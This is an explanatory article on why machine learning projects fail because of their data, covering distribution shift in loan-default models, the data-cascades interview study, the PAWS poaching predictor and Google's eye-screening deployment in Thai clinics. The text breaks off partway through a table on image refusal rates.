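# Why machine learning projects that look sound on paper fail in practice: data problems and the research on them

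## How a machine learning project depends on its data

In machine learning, programmers do not write a program's rules themselves. They gather examples, and an algorithm fits a rule to them, called a model. Banks use models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to warn of illness. A persistent problem is that a model can do very well when its builders test it and then badly once people rely on it. Often the algorithm is sound, but the examples came from the wrong people or the wrong years, or the answers recorded with them did not mean what the builders thought.

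Lending is a good example because whether a borrower repays is close to a yes-or-no outcome, and researchers can get years of real loan records. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default.

### A loan project from start to finish

The lender starts by choosing a question, and "will this person repay?" is too vague to compute. It needs a label, meaning the answer attached to each example, which the model learns to reproduce. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, ran a project of this kind on past records from Lending Club, an American company that matched individual investors with borrowers. Their label was whether a borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within 12 months of getting the loan, which is a common definition in the industry. It has costs all the same. A borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as a good one. And nobody can label a loan until a year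 after it goes out, so even a model trained on the freshest possible data reflects the borrowers of a year ago. (In other projects the label is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing people really care about, and the stand-in can be a poor one.)

The project next needs examples, each of which pairs a label with a set of features, the facts on file about the applicant, such as income, credit score and the reason for borrowing. The Lending Club records had 150 features per loan. Some of these are unsafe to use because the lender would not have them when deciding whether to lend. Amed and colleagues, for instance, removed the column on payment plans as a source of leakage, which inflates a model's score in testing but does not help it in use. The lender also never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it has labels only for applicants who received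 loans. Credit researchers call attempts to fill this gap reject inference. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) lists it among the concerns related to distribution shift in credit scoring.

The lender then divides its examples into a training set, which it gives to the algorithm, and a test set, which it holds back until the end so that it can check the model on loans not used to build it. Amed and colleagues were more careful than most and used four sets. They trained on 354,551 loans, tuned the models on 118,183 others from the same period, and used 99,120 later loans to choose among the candidates. They used a final set of 36,347 loans, from a still later period, to simulate live business.

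Fitting gets most of the attention in research. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the training labels as closely as possible, usually with some penalty for complexity. The lender then measures the model's accuracy on held-out loans, deploys it by using its predictions to approve or refuse loans, and monitors it by comparing predicted with actual defaults as they come in.

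### Sensitivity, precision and AUROC

Most models of this type produce a number for each applicant, and the lender flags everyone above some cut-off. Take an invented test set of 1,000 loans, 200 of which ended in default:

| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Repaid | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of real defaulters that the model flagged: 120 out of 200, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that were right: 120 out of 240, or 50%. The model's accuracy was 80%, since it gave the correct answer for 800 of the 1,000 loans, but a model that flagged nobody would also be 80% accurate.

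Precision depends heavily on how common defaults are. If only 100 of the 1,000 borrowers had defaulted, and the model still caught 60% of defaulters and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, it would raise 60 correct flags and 135 false ones. Precision would drop from 50% to 31% with no change to the model.

The most common measure in published work is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table above gives a crude version if we treat the model as only flagging or passing each borrower. For a random defaulter and a random repayer, the model flags the defaulter and passes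 the repayer 51% of the time (0.60 × 0.85). It flags both or passes both 43% of the time, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.51 + 0.215, or 0.725.

Amed and colleagues compared four quite different algorithms on the Lending Club loans, from logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) to neural networks. All four scored between 0.694 and 0.705 on loans from the same period as the training data. On later loans, every algorithm's score dropped by more than the 0.011 gap between the best and worst of them, and the neural network's fell to 0.655.

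### What a test score is worth

Write f for the model, x for an applicant's features, y for the label, and ℓ for the penalty that a wrong prediction carries. On a test set of n loans the score is an average:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The lender cares about something else, the penalty to expect over the applicants still to come, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the conditions under which the average is a fair estimate of the expectation. The test data must be independent of the model, so that the builders have not trained on them. The test cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, the same one that future cases will come from. And there must be enough of them. (AUROC averages over pairs of loans instead of single ones, but the same reasoning applies.)

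A lender can meet the size requirement by collecting more loans over time. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 loans has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, which shrinks to a quarter of a point on 100,000 loans. Independence mostly requires discipline. But no quantity of old loans can establish that past and future applicants come from a single distribution, because that assumption concerns people who have not applied yet. If next year's applicants differ, the extra 99,000 loans only make the estimate of accuracy on past applicants more precise.

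### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Its forms can be distinguished by splitting the data's distribution into two parts, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). P(x) is how common each set of features is, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given those features. In lending, P(x) describes the mix of applicants, and P(y|x) is how often applicants with a given profile default.

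In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as when a lender starts to advertise in poorer districts. In label shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes while P(x|y) stays the same, so defaulters as a group look the way they used to, and so do repayers. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), changes even though the same sort of people apply, perhaps because rents have risen and a low income no longer stretches as far.

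Here is an invented lender with one feature, low or high income, under each kind of shift:

| | Low-income share of applicants | Default rate, low income | Default rate, high income | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Label shift | 51.9% | 37.6% | 13.5% | 26% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 42% | 10% | 26% |

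The overall rate is the same in all three cases, so a lender that watches only its total losses cannot tell which has happened. It needs to know because the fix depends on the case. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the standard fixes.

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still valid, so the lender can reweight the old examples. Low-income examples count 1.6 times (80 divided by 50) and high-income examples 0.4 times. The lender needs only the new applicants' features to do this, so it doesn't have to wait for their outcomes. Reweighting fails if the new applicants are unlike anyone in the old data, because there are no similar examples to give extra weight.

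Under label shift, the lender can also estimate the new default rate without waiting a year for outcomes. The model described earlier flags 60% of defaulters and 15% of repayers. If the share of applicants it flags falls from 24% to 19.5%, the lender can solve 0.60p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.195 and find that p, the new default rate, is 10%. This estimate is right only if label shift is what happened. The textbook recommends that assumption where the outcome causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. Where the features cause the outcome, covariate shift is the more natural guess, and income and default look closer to that.

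No such trick works for concept shift. The lender has to collect new labels, and because it defines default over 12 months, they will arrive a year late. In the textbook's extreme case, the inputs stay exactly the same and every label flips. Without new labels, nobody could tell that anything had changed.

Changes in real data are seldom easy to sort into these types. Among the Lending Club loans, 18.6% defaulted in the training period and 11.8% in the final batch. Safer people may have been borrowing, or the same kinds of people may have been repaying more often, and the totals are consistent with either. A lender also can't tell from the size of such a change how much the model's performance has dropped. The model chosen for those loans had an AUROC of 0.705 on same-period loans and 0.679 in its twelfth month of simulated use. On a set of Indian two-wheeler loans that Amed and colleagues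 also studied, the default rate barely changed (17.7% against 17.1%), but the AUROC fell from 0.725 to 0.599. That last batch had only 4,188 loans, so some of the drop may be noise, but hardly all of it.

### How the mortgage models went wrong

The best-documented change in P(y|x) in lending comes from American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and applied it unchanged to later loans. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years. The model's average prediction was less than half that rate, 7.8 percentage points too low.

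In their explanation, a lender that keeps a mortgage on its own books bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to look into things no form captures, such as whether the applicant's job is safe or whether the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. After 2000, lenders increasingly sold their subprime loans to investors, who could check only documented facts like the credit score, and the lenders stopped looking into the rest. As a result, a borrower with a given score in 2004 was, on average, a worse risk than a borrower with the same score in 1998. If the lenders had recorded job security as a feature, some of this would have appeared as a change in the mix of applicants, so the kind of shift a lender faces depends partly on what it records.

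Rajan and colleagues argue that falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors. House prices did not fall nationally during the first two years of loans issued in 2004 or earlier. When the researchers refitted the model every year and gave it actual later house prices, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the error remained. As a control, they used the earliest loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before lending practice had changed much, and the average error was close to zero.

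That is good evidence that the relation changed, but weaker evidence that loan sales are the general reason such models fail. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied millions of mortgages of all grades issued between 2004 and 2016. They found that default models could be very inaccurate on later loans even after 2008, when the private market for selling on subprime loans had almost vanished. They attribute this more broadly to changes in the economy, which keep altering the link between what a lender knows when making a loan and what later happens to the borrower. Modern algorithms had the same problem. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

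### Watching a model in use

Because the distribution will shift, a lender has to keep checking and updating its model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans to measure the benefit of updating. A model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated averaged an AUROC of 0.608 from 2010 to 2018. Retraining it every year on the latest three years of loans raised the average to 0.661, while retraining only once and adjusting the predicted probabilities twice raised it to 0.641. Some of the gap may not be due to shift, because the records begin only in June 2007 and the model that was never updated therefore also had the least training data.

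Some changes come too fast for any yearly routine. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) reports on a survey of 26 banks from August 2020, a few months into the pandemic. About 35% of them said Covid had hurt their models' performance, but the survey did not measure by how much.

Decisions based on a model can also change the data it relies on. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default, and starts approving loans on that basis. Soon all the applicants wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, so their shoes no longer predict repayment.

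### Sound steps, failed system

Each decision in the loan project can be defended. Ninety days overdue within a year is a normal definition of default. A lender can learn only from loans it made. Holding back a random share of those loans for testing is standard practice, and a good result on the held-back loans is a sensible reason to go ahead. Together, these decisions can still produce a model that was trained on people the lender already favoured, is at least a year out of date, and was tested on more of the same people. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), a checklist for machine learning projects, uses the existing term "data cascades" for early data problems that carry through into later stages.

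The textbook chapter gives a first-hand account of a start-up in this position. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men, and it had samples from patients. Healthy older men were much harder to recruit, so it used blood from students on a university campus as the healthy comparison group. When it asked for help building a classifier, it was told that near-perfect accuracy would be easy to get, because the two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other ways unrelated to the disease. In real use, the classifier would have to distinguish patients from healthy older men, and those two groups would not differ in these ways. The company had wasted a large sum of money, and a test set drawn from the same blood samples would not have revealed the problem.

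## The interview study that named data cascades

The start-up with the blood test made its mistake when it chose whose blood to collect, and learned of it only when it asked for help with a classifier. In 2020 a team at Google Research asked people who build AI systems how they handle data from beginning to end, and heard many stories with that shape. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners working in areas where errors can hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis, credit, road safety and wildlife protection. They called the pattern a data cascade: compounding events in which a data problem causes harm later in a project and leaves technical debt behind. (Technical debt is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and cost more time later.)

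### Who the researchers asked

The interviews took place by video and phone between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three of the interviewees worked in India or mainly on Indian projects, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa, including ten in Nigeria. Just over half worked at start-ups. Health was the largest field, with 19 people.

The team found interviewees through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks, personal contacts and suggestions from other interviewees (snowball sampling). It looked for a particular kind of person (purposive sampling) and kept recruiting until further interviews added nothing new.

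Two researchers then read all the material independently, several times over, and each drew up a list of categories. The whole team argued these into three broad categories and 18 narrower ones. It also went through each transcript and recorded which cascades that person had experienced, and those tallies are the source of every percentage in the study. By this count 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four types. They published percentages, from which the following head counts can be worked out:

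| Type of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle contact with the physical world | 29 (54.7%) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 23 (43.4%) | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting reward systems | 17 (32.1%) | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 11 (20.8%) | 4 | 5 | 2 |

### The four types of cascade

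**Physical-world brittleness** usually started with data that were too clean. Teams collected images or sensor readings under controlled conditions to get better test scores, then installed the system somewhere dusty, wet or windy. An interviewee working on traffic violations in India said that even a slight camera movement in bad weather could make detection fail. Another, in health care, said that a drop of oil or water can blur an image and a model can classify the blur as cancer. Sometimes errors came from changes in the scene rather than problems with the sensor. An American team looked for landslides by comparing earlier and later images of the same ground, and its model misidentified clouds, new houses and new roads as landslides.

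These are mostly covariate shifts that reweighting old examples cannot fix. They took the longest to surface, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. Some teams' models failed completely, and some teams abandoned the project. A few had protected against this by adding noisy images to the training set.

**Inadequate domain expertise** means that developers made decisions that needed a doctor, an agronomist or a ranger, about what counted as the right answer, which records to discard and how to merge sources that disagreed. Most worked with experts, but mainly to collect data or to get help once the model had problems. One interviewee in India used an insurer's past claims decisions as labels and estimated that 10 to 15% were wrong, with no way to correct them. Teams generally learned of such errors from unhappy clients after building the model. They then had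 to relabel or collect more data, which was not always possible because they could afford to gather some data, such as data from underwater exploration, only once.

**Conflicting reward systems** arise because the people who collect the data have other jobs. Nurses, farmers and patrollers entered data for AI projects, usually without adequate pay and often without knowing what the data were for. Doctors on one Indian project cut a test short so often that 25 to 30% of the recordings lasted under ten minutes and were useless. A community health worker told a start-up founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality. In a few projects, field workers made data up. Paying more did not reliably fix the problem, since high payments sometimes led collectors to over-sample and skew the dataset. Teams tended to discover these problems well into deployment, and then paid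 for rework, switched to another data source or abandoned the project.

**Poor documentation across organisations** was the rarest type. A robotics developer lost four months of medical data because the records lacked basic descriptions and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. People usually noticed such problems by chance, while looking through records by hand, and then had to discard part or all of a dataset. One aquaculture team had a single chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so it wrote a plan beforehand and took detailed notes. A note of when people had stopped for lunch later saved a large part of the dataset.

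### Why the data work went undone

The study's title comes from an interviewee in Indian health care. New models led to publications, and publications led to jobs, while employers had no easy way to track or reward improvements to a dataset. Clients expected impressive accuracy and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection, so some teams tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. Training did not help much because courses used small, tidy datasets, while 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch in their jobs, often through field partners. American interviewees could more often start from existing satellite, sensor or public data, which may be part of the reason they reported fewer problems with expertise, rewards and documentation.

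Sambasivan and colleagues argue that these teams also lacked any measure that would have warned them. Accuracy and AUROC measure goodness of fit (how well a model reproduces the labels it is given), but not goodness of data. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a shorter account for Google's research blog, divides goodness of data into fidelity (how accurately and completely the data represent the real phenomenon) and validity (how well they explain it). There is no standard score for either.

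Their example is a model that predicts where poachers will strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a park has 1,000 squares and poachers have set one snare in each of 100 of them. Rangers search every square once and find one snare in five. Their records show 20 squares with poaching and 980 without, and 80 of those 980 entries are false. A model that picked exactly the 100 snared squares would have a precision of only 20% against these records. A model that had learned where snares are easy to spot and picked only the 20 recorded squares would get a perfect score while missing 80% of the snares. Testing on held-back records would favour the worse model, because the same rangers produced those records too.

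### Patrollers who disagreed with the map

Something similar happened to an interviewee who worked on wildlife conservation in India. The interviewee's team deployed a model that predicted likely poaching sites, and patrollers told them the sites were wrong. After working with the patrollers further, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were not in their data. The patrols were already short-staffed, so bad predictions could have concentrated them in some areas and pushed poachers into others.

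The published account is only a few sentences long. Sambasivan and colleagues do not name the park, give the model's test scores, or report whether the team repaired the model. The case is still a good example of a data cascade, because the fault was there when the team first collected its data and stayed hidden during development, and people who knew the area spotted it only after deployment.

There is some evidence that patrols push poachers elsewhere. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, analysed ranger records from two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016. They estimated the chance that rangers would find illegal activity in a given square kilometre from how attractive the spot was to poachers and how far rangers had walked there recently and in the previous period. Heavier past patrolling was associated with fewer finds later, in both parks and over every time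 span they tried. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, poaching finds in the surrounding squares were also associated with more finds in the square itself in the next period, which they interpret as poachers moving next door. A wave of poaching across a whole district would produce a similar pattern, so the evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for deterrence.

### How PAWS handles the snares nobody finds

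The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, is a much better documented attempt to predict poaching from ranger records. Computer scientists at several American universities developed it with park authorities and conservation groups. They knew from early on that patrols miss snares, and a field experiment in eastern Cambodia gives a rough estimate of how many.

In October 2011, O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, had seven teams hide 115 dummy snares and snare lines, made of plastic string, in 22 forest plots of one square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot separately, each aiming to walk about two kilometres in it. A single search found 20% of the dummies, and the two searches together found 30%. The searchers included local people recruited for their experience of hunting,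 so ordinary patrols may well do worse. (They also came across eight real snares and a real snare line.)

PAWS divides a park into one-kilometre squares and time into three-month periods. The label is 1 if rangers found signs of poaching in a square during a period and 0 if they did not. A 1 is reliable because a snare is direct evidence of poaching, but a 0 may mean either that there was no poaching or that a ranger passed through quickly and saw nothing. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers travel by motorbike, which probably makes the 0s less reliable. Only 155 of the 43,269 examples there are 1s.

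The first PAWS models had limited success. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which recounts the project's history, attributes this to the shortage of positive examples and to the models' failure to allow for missed snares. Another version, CAPTURE, represented missed snares explicitly, using hidden variables. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that a simpler collection of decision trees that ignored the problem ran faster and predicted better. Knowing about missed snares was therefore not enough, because the correction also had to work with small, messy data.

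The method that worked, iWare-E, uses the record of how far rangers walked. It trains a series of classifiers on different subsets of the data. The first might use every example, the next might drop the zeros from squares where rangers walked less than one kilometre, the next might drop those below two kilometres, and so on. Every subset keeps all the 1s, because a find is reliable however short the patrol. The strictest subsets have fewer zeros, but those come from squares that rangers searched properly. The system then combines the classifiers, using weights tuned on held-out data. Across three parks, this raised AUROC by 0.100 on average. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, a model built on decision trees went from 0.599 to 0.699.

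Those scores still come from labels that miss some snares, so they show how well PAWS predicts what rangers will find. Kong, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, a 2026 paper from the same line of research. Their model estimates separately whether poaching occurred and whether a given patrol would detect it, but they score it against detections because nobody can observe the true occurrence. They planned field pilots but had not yet run them.

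### What the field tests found

PAWS's developers had already tested earlier versions in the field with rangers. Their first trial, in Queen Elizabeth National Park, covered two areas for one month. Rangers found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of past months, but this was weak evidence because the trial had no comparison areas. In a later eight-month trial across 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas the model rated high-risk as in areas it rated low-risk.

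Xu and colleagues then ran the more demanding tests. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them into high, medium and low risk, and did not tell the rangers which was which. These are the numbers of patrolled squares in which rangers found poaching:

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
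| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | 0 |

The model's ranking is right in all four trials, but the Ugandan results are less impressive than they look. Rangers in Murchison Falls walked about 5 km in each high-risk square and 2.5 km in each low-risk one, and rangers find more snares on longer walks. Per 100 km walked, they found poaching in 8.5 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares. This measure slightly understates the model's performance, because a square counts only once however many snares it contains. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra walking as a sign that the rangers' instincts agreed with the model. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the rangers already knew some of what the model predicted.

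The first trial at Srepok is better evidence, because rangers walked similar distances per square in all three groups (2.3 to 2.8 km) and still found poaching in a third of the high-risk squares and none of the low-risk ones. The rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, against a usual two or three hundred, but that increase is harder to interpret. The ranger force had more than doubled since 2016, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing a trial with historical averages. They also claim that better route planning increases snare detection by 30%, but they calculated that figure by scoring the planned routes against the model's own predictions.

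The 30% comes from routes that avoid squares where the model is unsure, which are often the squares with the fewest past patrols. Rangers who follow these routes will keep gathering data in places they already know. This is a form of selective labels, a problem that comes up again with Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. Xu and colleagues point out that park managers could instead use the same uncertainty maps to send patrols where data are scarce.

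Talking to rangers improved PAWS in ways that more records could not have. They explained that many of Srepok's rivers are impassable in the wet season, so the team split the data by season. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that rangers rarely keep to one path, because they follow clues such as trampled grass, so there was no point in PAWS prescribing exact routes. On multi-day patrols they also needed campsites with running water. PAWS is still not a general solution. SMART, whose patrol software many parks use to record their data, offered PAWS as a trial version and described a visit to a reserve in Belize that had no snares, which were what PAWS had proved able to predict. The problems there were illegal logging and hunting with guns.

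### What the 92% can mean

The 92% is the study's best-known number and the easiest to misuse. It means that 49 of 53 interviewees described at least one episode that the researchers classed as a cascade. It does not mean that 92% of machine learning projects suffer from one, still less that 92% fail because of bad data. The unit is a person. Most of these people had spent four or five years or more in AI, and somebody with that much experience would have to be lucky never to have had a data problem that got worse. (Surveys that try to count failed projects come later, and have troubles of their own.)

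The sample was also not random. The team wanted people in high-stakes fields, where data are scarce and conditions are rough, and found many of them through its own contacts. If the 53 had been a random sample, the margin of error would run from roughly 82% to 97%, but that calculation doesn't apply to people chosen this way. The regional figures are even less reliable, because with only 14 African interviewees, one person changes a percentage by seven points. Most of the regional gaps are too small to be worth a follow-up, but the gap on conflicting rewards, 8 of 14 in Africa against 2 of 16 in the United States, is large enough.

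The study also relies entirely on what developers remembered and chose to tell, and a developer whose model failed may prefer to blame the data. The interviewers asked directly about the downstream effects of data quality, which may have encouraged such explanations. The researchers had hoped to watch people at work, but the pandemic prevented it. Interview studies in general have this limitation. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study on data quality and European regulation, acknowledges it too and recommends field observation. The limitation matters most for conflicting rewards, where developers describe the motives of nurses, doctors and patrollers whom the researchers did not interview.

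Sambasivan and colleagues did not calculate how often their coders agreed, because they regarded codes in this kind of research as part of the process of interpretation, not its product. That position is reasonable for finding themes but harder to defend when the codes are turned into percentages with a decimal place, because the totals then depend on where a coder draws the line. For example, one American wildlife researcher complained that field staff often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes and ruined the data. Sambasivan and colleagues classified this as a case of conflicting rewards, but another coder could reasonably have called it a hardware problem. If enough cases were like that, the order of the four types might change.

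The lack of a comparison group most weakens the claim that cascades are largely avoidable. Sambasivan and colleagues say that the teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, worked closely with experts, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. This advice is probably right, but only four interviewees reported no cascade, and the study cannot show how many teams did all those things and had a cascade anyway.

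Fifty-three interviews are still enough to show that these mechanisms exist, that they occur in fields as different as robotics and farming, and that teams often learn of them late.

### Interviews from 2026

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a smaller study, shows how the problem has changed now that AI produces data as well as using it. The project was based at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and the researchers interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. The first author coded all the interviews alone. The study does not report how common each problem was, so it avoids the trouble with the 92% figure.

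Several interviewees were using models to check data. An engineer working on driving data explained that an automatic script cannot tell when somebody has marked a lane in the wrong place, and there are too many recordings for people to check. So the team trains a model on all of them and looks for sequences where its error is unusually high, which often means that the label is wrong. But if the annotators all make the same mistake, the model will tend to learn it, and its error on those sequences will not stand out.

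Synthetic data, which a model or simulator generates, raised a similar concern. If a team generates thousands of examples from a handful of real ones, the new examples closely resemble the old ones, and the dataset grows without covering difficult edge cases. But one interviewee trusted synthetic measurements of outdoor depth more than real ones, because the real instruments were unreliable and the simulated scenes were exact.

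The newest problem concerned AI agents, which keep notes from earlier work and act on them. One interviewee described a coding agent with corrupted memory that responded strangely until somebody cleared the memory and reloaded the code. The original datasets were fine, so checking them would not have helped. Only three participants discussed agent memory in any depth, and Gopinath and colleagues present it as an emerging theme.

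A product owner who analysed car crashes described the closest parallel to the poaching records. The most violent crashes destroy the equipment that should record them. The interviewee said a team can study 10,000 crashes and think it understands them, while lacking the 10% that matter most, which account for 95% of fatal accidents. Better-paid data collectors or a more diligent team would not fix that.

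Gopinath and colleagues also point to a different cause from Sambasivan and colleagues, who mostly blame a culture that undervalues data. The 2026 interviewees described defects spreading through organisations with mature development practices. A fault could pass several stages that each looked correct, because every team was responsible for its own stage and nobody for the whole chain. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how much of the trouble comes from neglect and how much from divided responsibility. If divided responsibility causes a good part of it, rewarding people for data work will help less than the earlier study implies.

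## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Data can also be missing because researchers removed them for a good reason. A team testing a model on medical pictures will usually drop those too blurred or dark to read, since even a specialist cannot say what the right answer is. Google's model for diabetic eye disease did very well in a test of this kind on photographs from Thailand. When nurses there began using it on patients, it gave no result for more than a fifth of the pictures they took.

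Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can often prevent that, so people with diabetes need regular screening. A nurse can photograph the retina, but few people can read the photograph. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. The national screening programme, which began in 2013, aimed to screen at least 60% of patients but had reached fewer than half every year.

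### The test on stored photographs

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran the model on photographs from the programme's archives, taken in 2015 and 2017 from 7,517 patients in all 13 health regions. The model grades each picture on a five-step scale of severity and checks for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. It also judges whether the picture is gradable, meaning clear enough to grade. The researchers compared it with 13 people who read pictures for the programme, some of them eye doctors and others nurses or technicians. The target was retinopathy of at least moderate severity. Specificity in this table is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly passes:

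| | Model | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Specificity | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93.4% | 95.9% |

The adjusted rows correct for mistakes that the model and the grader shared. A panel of retina specialists settled the cases where the two disagreed about whether disease was at least moderate, but where they agreed, their answer usually counted as correct. The researchers had the panel check 5% of the agreed cases and estimated what the scores would have been if it had checked them all. Scores fell for both the model and the grader, but the model's lead in sensitivity stayed at about 25 percentage points.

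All these figures, including the adjusted ones, cover only 25,326 gradable images. The researchers excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the model, the regional grader or both had judged them ungradable. They also excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases, and warned that both exclusions may have inflated the model's performance.

The filter was quite good. Specialists reviewed about 1,000 pictures on which the model and the grader disagreed about quality, and agreed with the model 71% of the time. Such filtering is also common. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, a test of two other products, excluded 107 patients for poor image quality and reported results on the remaining 758. A clinic, however, still has to deal with the patients whose images are poor.

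### What happened in the clinics

Google then put the system into Thai clinics and sent researchers to observe and interview nurses at eleven clinics (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The visits lasted eight months and covered the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

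Before the system arrived, nurses emailed photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks and usually got an answer one to two weeks later. Most felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge its severity. They hoped the system would teach them to read the photographs better, and some wanted it to back them up in front of doctors who dismissed their assessments.

*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that nurses in the clinics were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model had learned from high-quality scans, and its designers had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, so nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures.

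Slow internet caused further delays, because the system sent every picture to a remote server. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. At two pictures each, uploads for ten patients would take at most half an hour, so something else must have taken most of the two hours. Engadget also mentions internet outages.

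Under the original rules, anyone whose picture the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thais with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, so the visit could take up a whole day. Nurses found these referrals especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected picture.

The researchers changed the rule during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected pictures together with the patient's medical records, and these patients no longer got an automatic referral. Beede says this spared people unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no numbers.

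### What a refusal rate does to accuracy

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have disease that needs a specialist. The model has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% on the pictures it accepts, roughly as in the archive test. It refuses 21% of patients, and for now the refusal rate is the same for the sick and the healthy. The result depends on what the clinic does with the 210 people it could not grade:

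| What happens to refused patients | Patients referred | Sick patients among them | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses nobody | 133 | 97 | 97% | 73% |
| All go to a specialist | 315 | 98 | 98% | 31% |
| None go to a specialist | 105 | 77 | 77% | 73% |
| A specialist first reads their pictures and can settle a third | 252 | 98 | 98% | 39% |

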